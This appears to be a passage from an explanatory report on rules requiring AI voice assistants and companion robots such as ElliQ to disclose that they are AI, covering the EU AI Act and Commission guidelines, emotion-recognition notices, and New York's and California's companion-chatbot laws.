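Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to voice assistants, AI companions and robotic pets. On a speaker, the assistant should say at the start that it is AI. A tone or the word "assistant" isn't enough. One notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users are elderly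 or may form an emotional attachment. The assistant must also say that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused.

The guidelines add a rule that AI contacting other people should state that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the assistant phones a neighbour after a fall, it could open with "This is an AI assistant calling on behalf of Mrs. Jansen at number 12. She needs help."

Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it, and this duty probably covers a mood score based on the sound of someone's voice. For Northside, those people would include a nurse whose voice the system also analyses. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, will not apply until 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator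 AKOS, confirms that this delay doesn't affect the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

American rules on companion chatbots come mainly from the states. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, a description that seems to fit ElliQ. The operator must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. It must also tell users they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who chats in short bursts might therefore hear one reminder a day.

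California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. It exempts stand-alone smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship from one conversation to the next or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. An update that adds memory and a warm personality could therefore bring an exempt speaker, such as one that only sets timers, under the law.

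California gives its strongest protections to children, and neither California nor New York has a special rule for older users. Neither state's law limits how often a companion may speak first, so a New Yorker who wants fewer interruptions has to rely on ElliQ's settings or ask the Office for the Aging to take the robot back.
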